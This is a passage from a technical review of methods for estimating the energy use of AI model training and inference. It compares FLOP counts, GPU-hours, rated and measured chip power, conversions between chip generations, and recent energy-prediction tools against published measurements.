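The rule has exceptions in both directions. Barba Roque and colleagues' copies came from one parent model, but FLOPs failed to rank them by energy use on one of the two tasks. Nguyen and Pan's networks belonged to one broad family, yet the energy per FLOP rose by 45% between the versions with 152 and 200 layers. Across families, FLOPs did better than the rule suggests. They correctly ranked all seven of Cortes and colleagues' networks by energy use, and the 0.87 correlation among the 1,200 classifiers spans convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids.

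The size of the gap in FLOPs relative to the likely spread in energy per FLOP matters more than whether the models belong to the same family. ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/32 differ by 2% in FLOPs and threefold in energy, so their order by FLOPs in the table is correct mostly by luck. ViT-B/16 has almost four times the FLOPs of ConvNeXt-Tiny but used only 17% more energy. A threefold spread in energy per FLOP between designs seems common for image models on the same chip, so a comparison across families needs a FLOP gap well above threefold before FLOPs alone can rank the models. Within a family, a 50% gap is probably enough if both models use the same number format, software and batch size and are large enough to keep the chip busy.

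These conditions are often missing when an assessor compares language models in commercial use. One provider may serve a model in FP8 with large batches while another serves a similar model in FP16 to a few users. Nguyen and Pan's 5.9-fold effect from batch size alone is larger than the difference in FLOPs between many competing models. The assessor can use FLOP counts to tell which model does more arithmetic, but needs to know how each provider runs its model to tell which uses more electricity.

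## Estimating energy from GPU-hours

The other common route to an energy estimate starts from the chips' running time:

energy = GPU-hours × average power per chip

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives this formula, with PUE as a further factor, for researchers who train models. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's first Llama models, uses the same calculation.

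GPU-hours have an advantage over an operation count because they come from the job itself, so they include any time the chips spent waiting for data. The assessor still has to guess the chips' power draw, but the power draw of a chip in use varies much less than its speed.

### Llama 4 Scout again

Meta reports 5.0 million GPU-hours for Scout, which comes to 3.5 GWh at the chip's rated power. An estimate from the operation count, assuming the chip runs at its peak FP16 speed, gives 0.8 GWh.

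Comparing the GPU-hours with the operation count also gives the utilisation. Scout's 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs over 5.0 million GPU-hours average 227 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 23% of the H100's FP16 peak. If Meta trained Scout in FP8, as it did Behemoth, utilisation was 11% of the FP8 peak. Maverick took 2.38 million GPU-hours for 22 trillion tokens, so its chips ran slightly faster, at about 26% of the FP16 peak.

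Both models fall short of the usual assumption of 30%, so that assumption gave only 2.7 GWh for Scout, almost a quarter less than the estimate from GPU-hours. Meta has not explained the low speed. Restarts, waiting for other chips and turning images into tokens would all add chip time that the 6 × N × D formula doesn't count.

Meta reports 1,354 tonnes of emissions for Scout, which is 0.387 kg per kWh if training used 3.5 GWh. Meta describes its power figure as adjusted for PUE, but 700 watts is exactly the chip's rating, so any adjustment must be in the emissions figure. Multiplying an average US grid intensity of 0.341 kg per kWh by a PUE of 1.13 gives about the same result.

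Many developers publish too little to estimate energy even this way. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) could establish GPU-hours for only 26% of the models in Epoch AI's database. It calculated them from the length of the run and the number of chips for 15% of the models, and from an operation count and the type of chip for another 11%. GPU-hours derived from an operation count include only an assumed inefficiency, so they have no advantage over the operation count itself.

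### Both proxies against measured runs

Patterson and colleagues published enough detail about five language models to test both methods. Google measured the power of its own systems during training, and OpenAI supplied measurements for GPT-3. The measured power includes each chip's share of the server's memory, fans, network connection and main processor. Google's chips are TPUs, which it designs for AI, and a TPU-hour counts in the same way as a GPU-hour.

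The table gives energy in megawatt-hours (MWh), excluding cooling and other facility overheads. The estimates in the last column use the average power Patterson and colleagues measured for each type of chip, 325 watts for Nvidia's V100 and 283 watts for the TPU v3.

| Model and chip | Measured | Operations at peak efficiency | Chip-hours × rated power | Chip-hours × typical measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
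| GPT-3, V100 | 1,170 | 210 | 1,070 | 1,150 |
| Meena, TPU v3 | 213 | 114 | 332 | 209 |
| Switch Transformer, TPU v3 | 163 | 84 | 299 | 188 |
| T5, TPU v3 | 77 | 41 | 111 | 70 |
| GShard-600B, TPU v3 | 22 | 14 | 34 | 22 |

For GPT-3, multiplying GPU-hours by rated power gives an energy estimate within 9% of the measured value, while the estimate from the operation count is 5.6 times too low. The V100s ran at only a fifth of their peak speed but drew close to their rated power throughout.

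Chip-hours were less accurate on Google's chips, overestimating energy by 45% to 84% at rated power. That is not clearly better than an operation count that gives 51% to 62% of the true figure. Patterson and colleagues explain that the V100 can raise its clock speed when it has power to spare, which keeps it near its rated power. The TPU v3 lacks this feature and averaged well below its rated 450 watts.

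Using a typical measured power reduces the largest error to 15%, for Switch Transformer (last column). This test slightly favors the method because the averages include the models in the table. But power varied little between jobs on the same type of chip, with a standard deviation of 10% for the TPU v3 and 2% for the V100. Patterson and colleagues therefore suggested that developers who can't measure their own job's power could use the average from several similar jobs.

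*Primer* (2021), a Google paper on finding more efficient transformer designs, estimated the emissions of its design search from those of an earlier one. Patterson and colleagues had calculated that the earlier search, which used 1,360 days of TPU v2 time, emitted 3.2 tonnes of CO2e. *Primer* scaled this figure to its own search's 1,146 days and corrected for a slightly better PUE and a cleaner electricity supply, which gave 2.06 tonnes. The method works because both searches ran similar work on the same type of chip.

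### Rated power and real power

Nvidia rates a complete server with eight H100s at 10.2 kW. The chips account for 5.6 kW of that, and the processors, memory, networking and fans make up the rest.

Newkirk and colleagues tested both ratings against measurements of nine training runs. Some came from a single server at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The rest came from the provider Sustainable Metal Cloud, which had submitted power readings to MLPerf, an industry benchmark, for jobs on up to 64 servers. Five of the runs show the range:

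| Training run | Servers | Average power per server | Share of the 10.2 kW rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 13 billion parameters | 1 | 7.79 kW | 76% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 64 | 7.67 kW | 75% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 64 | 5.91 kW | 58% |
| ResNet, 4,096 images at a time | 1 | 5.76 kW | 56% |
| ResNet, 512 images at a time | 1 | 4.60 kW | 45% |

The Brookhaven server drew only 8.4 kW, or 82% of its rating, even in a stress test that loaded every processor. Manufacturers rate a server for the worst case so that buyers install enough wiring and cooling, and ordinary training never reached that level.

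Newkirk and colleagues report an average error of 37% when they estimated energy from the server's power rating and 27% when they used the chips'. Estimates from the server's rating were too high for all nine runs. The chips' rating leaves out the rest of the server, so those estimates were too low for eight runs. The exception was the ResNet run with the small batch, in which the chips spent much of their time waiting for data.

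The 37% figure may understate how much the server's rating overestimates power. The rating is 31% higher than the average measured power for the heaviest run and 122% higher for the lightest, with a median of 51% across runs. The researchers may have divided the gaps by the rating instead of by the measured power, which gives an average close to 37%.

In *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?*, Mytton drew a rule of thumb of 75% of rated power from an earlier talk by Newkirk, but warned that the range was wide. The 75% figure holds for the server's rated power during heavy training. Applying it to the chip's 700-watt rating gives 525 watts, but each chip's share of the server's power was about 950 watts in the heaviest runs.

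*GemMaroc* (2025), a paper on adapting a language model to Moroccan Arabic, makes its energy estimate worse by correcting twice for the same thing. It assumes that an H100 draws 500 watts on average, then subtracts 10% because chips seldom sustain their full rating, which the average already accounts for. This gives 450 watts per chip and, with a PUE of 1.3, 28 kWh for 48 GPU-hours. At the power draw of the busy servers in the table, the same hours would use about 60 kWh.

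### Why a calibrated estimate does better

Newkirk and colleagues also fitted a formula to the measurements, and its average error was 11%. For a transformer, it is

power per server = 1.86 kW + 6.89 kW × log x ÷ (5.11 + log x)

where x is the number of FLOPs each server performs in one training step and the logarithm is to base 10. The 1.86 kW is what the server draws when idle. The second term rises with the workload and levels off. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama, x is 6.0 × 10¹⁸, and the formula gives 7.3 kW against the measured 7.8 kW.

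An operation count works better here than in the previous section because Newkirk and colleagues used it only to estimate power, which varies much less than running time. They took the running time from the record of the job. An assessor who divides FLOPs by a chip's efficiency relies on the count for both power and running time.

The FLOP count contributes very little to the estimate. FLOPs per server per step differ by a factor of 2,600 between the transformer runs, but the formula's estimate changes only from 7.0 to 7.3 kW. A fixed figure of about 7.1 kW would have been nearly as accurate. Most of the improvement comes from measuring whole servers during real training, and an assessor can get it without knowing anything about the training steps.

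The formula also predicted four runs that were not used to fit it, with an average error of 5.4%. It is less reliable for jobs that leave the chips idle much of the time. Newkirk and colleagues left the small-batch ResNet run out of the final fit because its chips were busy only 36% of the time. For that run the formula gives 6.2 kW, 35% more than the server drew. The largest job used 512 chips, but commercial training runs use tens of thousands, and communication between servers might change the average at that scale.

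If Meta's servers behaved like the ones in the study, Scout's 5.0 million GPU-hours, or 625,000 server-hours, would have used about 4.6 GWh at 7.3 kW per server. Using the server's rating would give 6.4 GWh, and the chip rating that Meta used gives 3.5 GWh. The highest of these estimates is 1.8 times the lowest, while the estimates from the operation count differ by a factor of almost seven.

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta warned that a GPU's actual power depends on its utilisation and is likely to differ from the rating. Meta's estimate may be too high for the chips alone, but the measurements above suggest that it is too low for the servers as a whole.

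### Running time when the chips are out of sight

Users of a hosted model can't see its GPU-hours, but they can time its answers. Two studies from 2026 tested whether response time can serve as a proxy for energy use.

Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026), in *This Is Taking Too Long*, used two models that the developer Mistral offers both for download and through its API. They ran 100 prompts on six kinds of Nvidia hardware, in batches of eight, and repeated the set ten times. Then they sent the same prompts to Mistral's API and compared the time per token. They assumed that a chip under heavy load draws roughly constant power, which would make energy proportional to time.

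For the larger model, Mistral-NeMo, the service took about 7 milliseconds per token, close to the 6 to 7 milliseconds on the H100 and H200 and well below the 11 to 12 on the older A100. The match was looser for Mistral-7B, but the service's time was still closer to those of the newer chips. Krupp and colleagues concluded that the service probably runs on hardware of the H100's generation, and that time per token is a reasonable proxy for the service's energy use.

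The evidence supports the guess about the hardware better than the conclusion about energy. Krupp and colleagues had no data on the energy used by Mistral's service, so they couldn't check their estimate. A provider can serve many users on one chip, and a user can't tell from the waiting time how many others share it. Krupp and colleagues list testing only one batch size and one GPU as limitations. If Mistral's batches were larger than eight, the energy per token could be well below the estimate even with identical timing.

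The tests on the researchers' own hardware also show that time alone is not enough to estimate energy. Mistral-7B took 8.1 to 8.8 milliseconds per token on the three A100 cards and 4.8 to 5.6 on the newer ones, yet the energy per token was between 0.9 and 1.1 milliwatt-hours on all six. The newer cards finished sooner but drew more power, so an estimate has to multiply time by the power draw of the card used.

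Krupp and colleagues found that estimating energy from 90% of rated power gave results 16% to 43% lower than their measurements. However, their measured energy for the H100 works out to an average of 758 watts, more than a 700-watt chip can sustain, so their measurement software must have counted something besides the chip.

In *EnergyLens*, Palladino, Palermo and colleagues (2026) considered operators who control the hardware and want to know which settings use the least energy. They ran several language models on Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips and varied how each model was spread across several chips. In more than 20% of the configurations they tested, the fastest setting did not use the least energy.

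The energy used per GPU-hour depends partly on how chips share the work. An operator can split every layer of the model between chips, which then work simultaneously and constantly exchange results. This shortens the answer time but keeps all the chips at high power. Alternatively, each chip can hold different layers and pass its results to the next one. This doesn't shorten the answer time, but a chip can drop to a lower power while it waits for its turn. Measurements of running time don't reflect that saving.

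Palladino and colleagues estimated energy in two ways. One multiplied predicted answer time by power, and the other used a formula fitted to energy measurements. Both used 50 measurements for each combination of model and hardware. For Mistral-7B on Nvidia chips, the average error was 36% for the time-based method and 13% for the formula. The time-based method picked the most efficient setting in 61% of 940 scenarios, compared with 88% for the formula. For Mistral-7B, the time-based method correctly ranked 96% of pairs when it had a power reading for each setting, but only 67% when it used one average power for all settings.

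The energy figures look too low for settings with several chips. Splitting the layers over four chips cut the answer time of the larger models by 60% to 64% and reportedly cut their energy by 67% to 71%. Four chips running for 38% of the time use about 1.5 times as much chip time as one chip, so each would have had to average a fifth of the single chip's power. It seems more likely that the readings cover only one of the four chips. If so, the true ranking of the settings could be quite different.

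Counting chip time instead of answer time also removes part of the problem. If two chips finish a request in 60% of the time one chip needs, the answer arrives sooner but chip time rises by 20%. GPU-hours include that increase, but they don't reflect the drop in power when a chip waits for its turn, so an operator who wants the lowest-energy setting has to measure energy.

### The architecture-search estimate

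The best-known failure of a chip-time estimate is in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). The paper estimated the emissions of a neural architecture search, in which a computer trains many candidate designs to find a better one. Google had used the search to find the Evolved Transformer, an improved version of the original transformer. The estimate was 284 tonnes of CO2, roughly five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car. Patterson and colleagues, who had Google's records, put the actual figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower.

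The method worked reasonably well for ordinary training. Strubell and colleagues trained each model for up to a day while sampling the power drawn by a GPU and by its server's processor and memory. They multiplied the average power by the training time that the model's developers had reported, then by the PUE. This gave 201 kWh for the large version of the original transformer. Patterson and colleagues later calculated 316 kWh from measurements on the P100, the Nvidia chip that the model's developers had used.

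For the search, Strubell and colleagues started from Google's report of 979 million training steps. A standard model took 10 hours for 300,000 steps on Google's TPU v2, which gives an estimate of 32,623 TPU-hours. This was very close to the 32,640 TPU-hours Google had used, running 200 chips for 6.8 days. But Google had not published the chip's power, so Strubell and colleagues estimated how long the search would have taken on P100s. The large transformer took 84 hours on eight P100s for 300,000 steps, so they estimated 2.2 million GPU-hours for the search.

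The search had in fact trained much smaller models on a simplified task, and Google scaled up only the best designs. Patterson and colleagues say that this was hard to see from the original paper, and they attribute a factor of 18.7 to it. The remaining factor of 4.7 comes from the hardware and the building. Dividing it by the ratio of the two PUE values gives the share of each:

| Assumption | What happened | Effect on the estimate |
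|---|---|---|
| Every candidate was a full-size model | The search used small models | 18.7 times too high |
| Nvidia P100 | Google's TPU v2 | about 3.3 times too high |
| Average data centre, PUE 1.58 | Google's data centre, PUE 1.10 | about 1.4 times too high |

Carbon intensity played no part, because both calculations used about 0.43 kg per kWh.

Strubell and colleagues would have come much closer if they had had a power figure for the TPUs. At the chip's 280-watt rating, which appears in the later paper, and the same PUE of 1.58, their TPU-hours give 14,400 kWh, about twice the actual 7,500 kWh. Nearly all of the remaining error in their estimate came from basing it on a different chip from the one that ran the search.

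Newspapers then made the figure more misleading by presenting it as the emissions from training one model. Developers run a search once for a type of problem and reuse the design it finds. Patterson and colleagues calculate that using the Evolved Transformer saved 48.5 tonnes in training the chatbot Meena alone, about 15 times what the search had emitted. Most of the researchers on that paper worked at Google, so they had the records needed to correct the figure, but also an interest in correcting it. The underlying numbers of chips, days and watts are consistent with one another.

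### What reported GPU-hours leave out

Even an exact GPU-hour figure covers only the work the developer chose to count, usually the final training run. Strubell and colleagues had complete logs for one of their own models, a language-analysis system called LISA. Training it once took 120 GPU-hours, but the whole 172-day project used 239,942 GPU-hours across 4,789 jobs, some of which crashed within minutes. An energy estimate based only on the final run would have been about 2,000 times too low for the project.

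The ratio is far lower for large models, because repeating a month-long run thousands of times would be too expensive. Developers test ideas on smaller models and shorter runs instead. Patterson and colleagues mention one automated search in which exploration used about as many resources as the final training.

Development may have taken a larger share of the energy for Meta's first Llama models. *LLaMA* estimates that the company used 2,048 A100 chips for about five months to develop them, or roughly 7.5 million GPU-hours. At the A100's rated power of 400 watts, that is 3 GWh. Krupp and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.5 GWh for training the largest model in the family, a sixth of the total. Both numbers are rough, and the five months include the final runs of the smaller models. Still, an assessor who doubles the energy of the final run to allow for experiments may underestimate the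 total.

Meta's figures for Llama 4 have a similar gap. The 7.38 million GPU-hours for Scout and Maverick cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from its main data. Meta gives no hours for its fine-tuning, evaluation or data annotation. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gave the company no point on whether it disclosed the compute used in experiments. It also gave no point for training energy, since Meta had reported watts and hours but had not multiplied them to get energy.

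A GPU-hour total may or may not include failed runs and restarts. A developer that adds up billing records will include them, while one that multiplies the length of the successful run by the number of chips will not. The same is true of hours when chips are reserved but idle. An idle H100 server draws about 1.8 kW, so a reserved cluster of 2,500 servers that waits a week for its next job uses about 760 MWh, more than half of what the servers that trained GPT-3 used. Leaving those hours out omits this electricity from the estimate, while counting them at the server's rated power overstates it more than fivefold.

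## Carrying an estimate over to another generation of chips

The measured training runs in the previous section used V100s, H100s and Google's TPU v3. Nvidia has since released two more generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Rubin alone brought in $20 billion in the quarter Nvidia reported in November 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Assessors therefore often have a measurement from one generation and a job that ran on another.

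The energy used per GPU-hour and per FLOP changes between chip generations. In one hour at rated power, an A100 uses 0.4 kWh and can perform up to 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in FP16, while a Blackwell chip uses 1.2 kWh and can perform up to 9 × 10¹⁸. At rated power, a million GPU-hours therefore uses 400,000 kWh on A100s and 1.2 million kWh on Blackwell chips, and the maximum number of FLOPs differs about eightfold.

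Energy per FLOP also changes between generations. Dividing rated power by peak speed gives 1.28 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FP16 operation on an A100 and 0.48 on a Blackwell chip. Developers also switch to shorter number formats when new chips support them. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth in FP8, which the A100 can't use, so a FLOP from that run involves less work than one from a run on A100s.

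### What the specifications leave out

The table uses the most powerful version of each chip. *EnergAIzer* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the A100 and H100 figures and Blackwell's rated power. The FP8 speeds and the other Blackwell figures are Nvidia's specifications. The last two columns divide peak speed and memory bandwidth by rated power.

| Chip | Rated power | Peak FP16 speed, trillion FLOP/s | Peak FP8 speed, trillion FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth, trillion bytes/s | Trillion FP16 FLOPs per joule | Billion bytes read per joule |
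|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 W | 312 | no FP8 | 2.04 | 0.78 | 5.1 |
| H100 | 700 W | 989 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 1.41 | 4.8 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 1,200 W | 2,500 | 5,000 | 8.0 | 2.08 | 6.7 |

From the A100 to Blackwell, peak FP16 speed rose eightfold, but rated power tripled, so operations per joule rose only 2.7 times. Memory efficiency improved even less. A Blackwell chip can read 1.3 times as many bytes per joule as an A100, and an H100 can read slightly fewer than an A100. When a language model generates answers for a few users, memory speed is the limit, so this work gains much less from a new chip than the peak speeds imply.

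Laboratory measurements also suggest a smaller gain. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* lists separate measurements by Antepara and colleagues of the energy use of the chips' arithmetic units and memory. An FP16 operation took 0.70 picojoules on the A100 and 0.52 on the H100, a saving of 26%, whereas the specifications imply 45%. Reading one bit from memory took 13.11 picojoules on the A100 and 11.68 on the H100, a saving of 11%.

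Much of the remaining advertised gain comes from shorter number formats. Operations per joule rise 5.3-fold from the A100 in FP16 to Blackwell in FP8, and half of that comes from the format. In Yang and Armour's measurements on real language models, FP8 saved only about a quarter of the energy.

Some published speeds are also twice what an ordinary model can reach. Nvidia often quotes speeds "with sparsity", which assume that half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for energy per token as the measure of inference, lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 in BF16, a 16-bit format, which is exactly twice the figure without sparsity. Using it for an ordinary model halves the energy estimate.

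A chip's rated efficiency also depends on which version the assessor looks up. Nvidia sells A100s rated at 250 watts and at 400 watts with the same peak speed. *WattGPU* (Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez, 2026) lists an H100 at 400 watts and its successor with faster memory, the H200, at 700 watts. Both have a peak of 835 trillion FLOP/s, so the newer chip looks 43% less efficient. Depending on the versions compared, the H100 appears 1.1 to 2.7 times as efficient as the A100.

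Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin generates ten times as many tokens as Blackwell for the same power, according to 박 (2026), *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, on the Korean news site iNews24. The article doesn't specify the model, batch size or number format. Operations per joule rose only 2.7-fold over the two generations before Rubin, so most of a tenfold gain would probably have to come from shorter number formats, faster links between chips and favourable workloads. An assessor shouldn't divide a Blackwell estimate by ten without evidence from a similar workload.

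### Converting between chips

The quickest conversion uses the ratio of peak speed per watt:

energy on new chip ≈ energy on old chip × (old FLOP/s per watt ÷ new FLOP/s per watt)

This works if both chips reach a similar share of their peak speed, use the same number format and run near their rated power. Training large transformers comes closest to meeting these conditions. The V100s that trained GPT-3 and the H100s that trained Llama 4 Scout both ran at roughly a fifth of their FP16 peak, so the ratio would have given a reasonable estimate of one job's energy use from the other's.

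If someone has run the same workload on both chips, the assessor can use the measured throughput, meaning the work completed per second:

energy on new chip ≈ energy on old chip × (new power ÷ old power) × (old throughput ÷ new throughput)

The ratio includes the time the chips spend waiting for memory, which peak speeds leave out. It applies only to jobs that resemble the test in model size, number format and batch size. The power figures should also come from the test rather than from the specifications.

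Suppose a language model of about 8 billion parameters used 100 kWh on A100s, and an assessor wants to know what the same work would have used on H100s. Peak speed per watt rose from 0.78 to 1.41 trillion FLOP/s, so scaling by that ratio gives 55 kWh.

For the throughput method, the assessor can use timings from Krupp and colleagues, whose newer cards ran Mistral-7B about 1.6 times as fast as their A100s in batches of eight. The newer cards' rated power is 1.75 times as high, at 700 watts compared with 400. Adjusting for both speed and power gives about 108 kWh.

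| Method | A100 job of 100 kWh, converted to H100 |
|---|---|
| Peak FP16 speed per watt | 55 kWh |
| Laboratory energy per operation and per bit | 74–89 kWh |
| Measured throughput and rated power | 108 kWh |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of two, and only the lower one implies that the H100 saves energy. The throughput estimate is more believable for this job, because energy per token was about the same on all the cards in the same tests. The measured speed-up of 1.6 matches the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths (1.64 for the A100 in the table), while peak speed rose by a factor of 3.2. A batch of eight evidently left most of the H100's extra arithmetic capacity idle. Larger batches would use more of that capacity and move the true figure towards 55 kWh.

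Moving a model to different hardware can multiply its energy use by roughly 0.5 to 2.2, but the ranking of models by energy use usually stays the same. An inaccurate conversion between chips is therefore less of a problem when comparing models than when estimating an absolute figure.

Assessors of whole fleets often use H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same combined peak speed. In FP16, an A100 counts as 0.32 H100-equivalents and a Blackwell chip as 2.5. The unit is useful for adding up computing capacity across different kinds of chip, but it is a poor basis for an energy estimate, because multiplying H100-equivalents by 700 watts assumes that every chip is as efficient as an H100. A thousand A100s would be estimated at 221 kW instead of 400 kW, and a thousand Blackwell chips at about 1,770 kW instead of 1,200 kW. To estimate energy, the assessor needs the number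 of chips of each type and the power of each type.

All these conversions assume that the chips are busy. Fadel Argerich and colleagues considered a server that runs Llama 3.1 8B for a trickle of requests and has to produce a token at least every 25 milliseconds. By peak speed per watt, the H100 is the best of their chips, with more than twice the ratio of the A30, an older and smaller chip. Yet the A30 drew 43% less power, because the server had to stay on all day and the H100 had little to do. (The H100 therefore drew about 75% more than the A30, not 43% more, as the paper's conclusion puts it.)

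### The alpha-FLOPs correction

Measuring a throughput ratio requires a run on both chips. Asperti, Evangelista and Marzolla hoped that a corrected operation count would reduce that work. In *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (2021), they studied convolutional layers on the Quadro T2000, an Nvidia laptop GPU.

A FLOP count alone can be a poor predictor of running time. In one test, all the layers needed 327.68 million FLOPs, but their times differed widely. A layer that multiplied 12,800 inputs by one large table of parameters took 6.4 milliseconds, while a layer that applied a table one-sixteenth the size at 16 positions of a small image took 0.45 milliseconds, about a fourteenth of the time. The chip can process the positions of an image in parallel, so extra positions add operations but little time.

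Asperti and colleagues multiplied the operation count by a factor, alpha, that shrinks as the number of positions grows:

α = ((S_K + β × (S − S_K)) ÷ S)^γ

Here S is the number of positions in the image and K is the width of the filter. S_K grows slowly with K and equals 1 when K is 1. β is the share of the full time that each additional position adds, and γ adjusts the curve to fit the measurements. The fitted values for filters of width 1 are β = 0.02 and γ = 0.99. With 16 positions, α comes to 0.083, so the layer should take a twelfth as long as the large table, which is close to the measured fourteenth.

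An assessor could fit β and γ for a new chip from a limited set of timings and then estimate the running time of any layer. Asperti and colleagues thought this would be easy, because their preliminary tests suggested that β and γ varied less between chips than they had expected.

Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, repeated the laptop experiments on Nvidia's RTX 4090, a desktop card with 16 times as many processing cores. They confirmed that layers with equal FLOPs can take very different times, and that adding image positions increases the time less than widening filters does. Everything ran about ten times as fast as on the laptop.

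The correction worked much less well. It came within about 5% in the experiment with width-1 filters and small images, where the original had also done well. It underestimated times in most other experiments, by about half when the researchers varied image width. In one experiment its estimates were close to zero, and the typical error reached 82% of the range of measured times. For filters wider than 1, the fitted value of γ rose from 0.56 on the laptop chip to 1.06, above the maximum of 1 that the original formula allows, and β rose almost eightfold.

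One reason is that running time on the RTX 4090 did not rise smoothly. Barba Roque and Cruz timed every image width from 1 to 650, where the original study had sampled 32. The time stayed almost level over long stretches, then jumped at widths such as 164, 246, 328 and 492. Layers whose number of output channels (the values a layer produces at each position) was a multiple of four ran 17–20% faster than layers with slightly more or fewer channels. In another test, a slightly wider filter cut the time from 0.69 to 0.44 milliseconds, although the FLOPs stayed the same.

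Barba Roque and Cruz suggest two causes, and a smooth formula can't reproduce the effect of either. A slightly larger input can overflow the chip's fast on-chip memory and force extra reads from the slower main memory. Nvidia's software also switches between several convolution algorithms depending on the input size.

Some of the failure may come from the replication. Asperti and colleagues published their timings but not the code that measured them or fitted the formula, and they didn't name the software library they used. The code they did publish multiplied every estimate by 0.0375, a factor the paper doesn't mention. Barba Roque and Cruz had to guess the missing details and treated the factor as a third value to fit. They also can't tell whether the laptop chip had similar jumps that the coarser sampling missed.

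Both studies timed single layers, so the size of the errors doesn't carry over directly to the energy use of a language model. The jumps still matter for anyone converting an estimate with a handful of benchmark runs, because two almost identical configurations can differ in running time by a fifth or more. The benchmark should therefore match the real job's settings exactly.

### Predicting energy for chips without measurements

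Several methods from 2026 do more than apply a single correction factor. EnergAIzer, by Lee and colleagues at MIT and IBM, estimates a chip's power from the list of operations in a workload. Standard software splits large matrices into blocks in predictable ways, so EnergAIzer can calculate how long the memory and arithmetic units are busy. It multiplies the share of time each unit is busy by a power value fitted to measurements, then adds the chip's idle power. An estimate takes about two seconds, compared with up to an hour and a half for detailed simulation.

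Fadel Argerich and colleagues trained a statistical model, WattGPU, on 42 language models with up to 27 billion parameters and eight Nvidia data-centre chips, from the V100 to the H200. Its only inputs are public specifications of the chip and the language model. To test it on chips outside its training data, they left out each chip in turn and predicted its power from the other seven.

*WattLayer* (Sardi, Alberi Morel and colleagues, 2026) estimates the energy of each layer of a network and adds the results. Its test covered 295 network designs for three kinds of task. The table also includes the H100 formula from *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, discussed in the second section.

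| Method | What it estimates | Error on chips in its data | Error on chips left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnergAIzer | Chip power | 8.0% (A100), 8.2% (A10) | 9.1% (faster A100), 6.7% (H100), 12.7% (L40S) |
| WattGPU | Chip power | 1.6% for large batches, 5.5% for servers | 3.4% for large batches, 13.5% for servers |
| WattLayer | Energy | 19.6% (H100, A100, GTX Titan X) | Not tested |
| *From Tokens to Watt-hours* | Energy | 5–27% (H100) | Not tested |

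EnergAIzer's errors are averages. Those for WattGPU and WattLayer are medians, which hide the worst cases.

The two methods with results for unseen chips predict power, but an energy estimate also needs running time. WattGPU's estimate of the time per token was off by 24.9% for large batches on chips left out of its data, so combining its power and time estimates would probably give an energy figure that is off by about a quarter. Lee and colleagues report time errors of 9% to 11% on the chips they measured but don't report any for other chips.

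For large batches, rated power alone would have been nearly as accurate as WattGPU. It was off by 4.4%, because a chip with a constant supply of work draws close to its rated power. For servers that wait for requests, the typical error from rated power was 190%, so WattGPU is most useful for lightly used machines.

A simple rule also ranked chips well by speed in the server tests. It estimates the time per token by dividing the model's size in memory by the chip's memory bandwidth. Its typical error was 30%, but it put the chips in the right order slightly more often than WattGPU did on unseen chips. An assessor who only needs to know which of two chips will answer faster can use their specifications.

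Lee and colleagues limit how far EnergAIzer can carry over to other chips by assuming that an operation or a memory read takes the same energy on every chip. They attribute the larger error on the L40S, which has a different type of memory, to this assumption. The laboratory figures above contradict it for the H100 as well, so the error there may be as low as 6.7% partly because some errors cancel out. Zewe (2026) adds in *A faster way to estimate AI power consumption*, an article from MIT's news office, that the method suits future chips only if the hardware doesn't change drastically. Lee and colleagues also tested only small models on single chips, and EnergAIzer doesn't yet cover communication between chips, which large models need.

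WattLayer can't yet estimate energy for a chip that the researchers haven't measured. The slides *Estimate Inference Energy of Neural Network* (2026) list one model for all hardware as a next step. They also give median errors of 22%, 34% and 46% for the three tasks tested separately. All are above the headline 19.6%, so that figure must come from a different mix of test cases. WattLayer still did far better than a straight line fitted to operation counts, which had median errors from 54% to more than 2,500% when fitted to the same mix of tasks.

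*From Tokens to Watt-hours* gives values for both the A100 and the H100, so its estimates can be converted from one chip to the other. For an 8-billion-parameter model with a prompt and answer of 500 tokens each, the H100 estimate is 20% below the A100 estimate. However, the conversion depends on the split between arithmetic and memory, which is doubtful. The formula uses six FLOPs per parameter for each token, although generating a token takes about two. For a 24-billion-parameter model, it also assumes that a whole request reads only a tenth of the parameters from memory, whereas a real chip reads nearly all of them for every new token.

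Fitted factors make up for this on the H100. The paper reports errors of 5–27%, but these come from four models in the study that supplied the data for the fit, so they are not an independent test. It also gives the same estimate for the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, although one used 30% more energy than the other. The paper advises refitting the factors for any other generation of chip.

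A model's accuracy can drop outside its authors' tests, as happened with AccelWattch, an older tool for Nvidia's V100. Lee and colleagues list its power error as 7.5% to 9.2%, but *Wattchmen* (2026) found that its energy estimates were off by 32% on air-cooled V100s and 17% on water-cooled ones. The alternative that *Wattchmen* proposes, based on the energy of individual chip instructions, had average errors of 14% on the air-cooled V100, 11% on the A100 and 12% on the H100.

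The results reported for these methods don't include any Blackwell or Rubin chips. For those chips, a measured run of a similar model is a better basis for an estimate than a prediction extrapolated from the H100.

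## Adding what the data centre uses beyond the chips

Most of the estimates so far stop at the chip or the server. A data centre also powers spare machines, a network, and the equipment that cools everything and converts the grid's electricity for use. Llopis-Garcia (2026), in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, offers a method for companies that buy AI services. It turns chip energy into facility energy with three multipliers:

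facility energy = chip energy × host uplift × idle uplift × PUE

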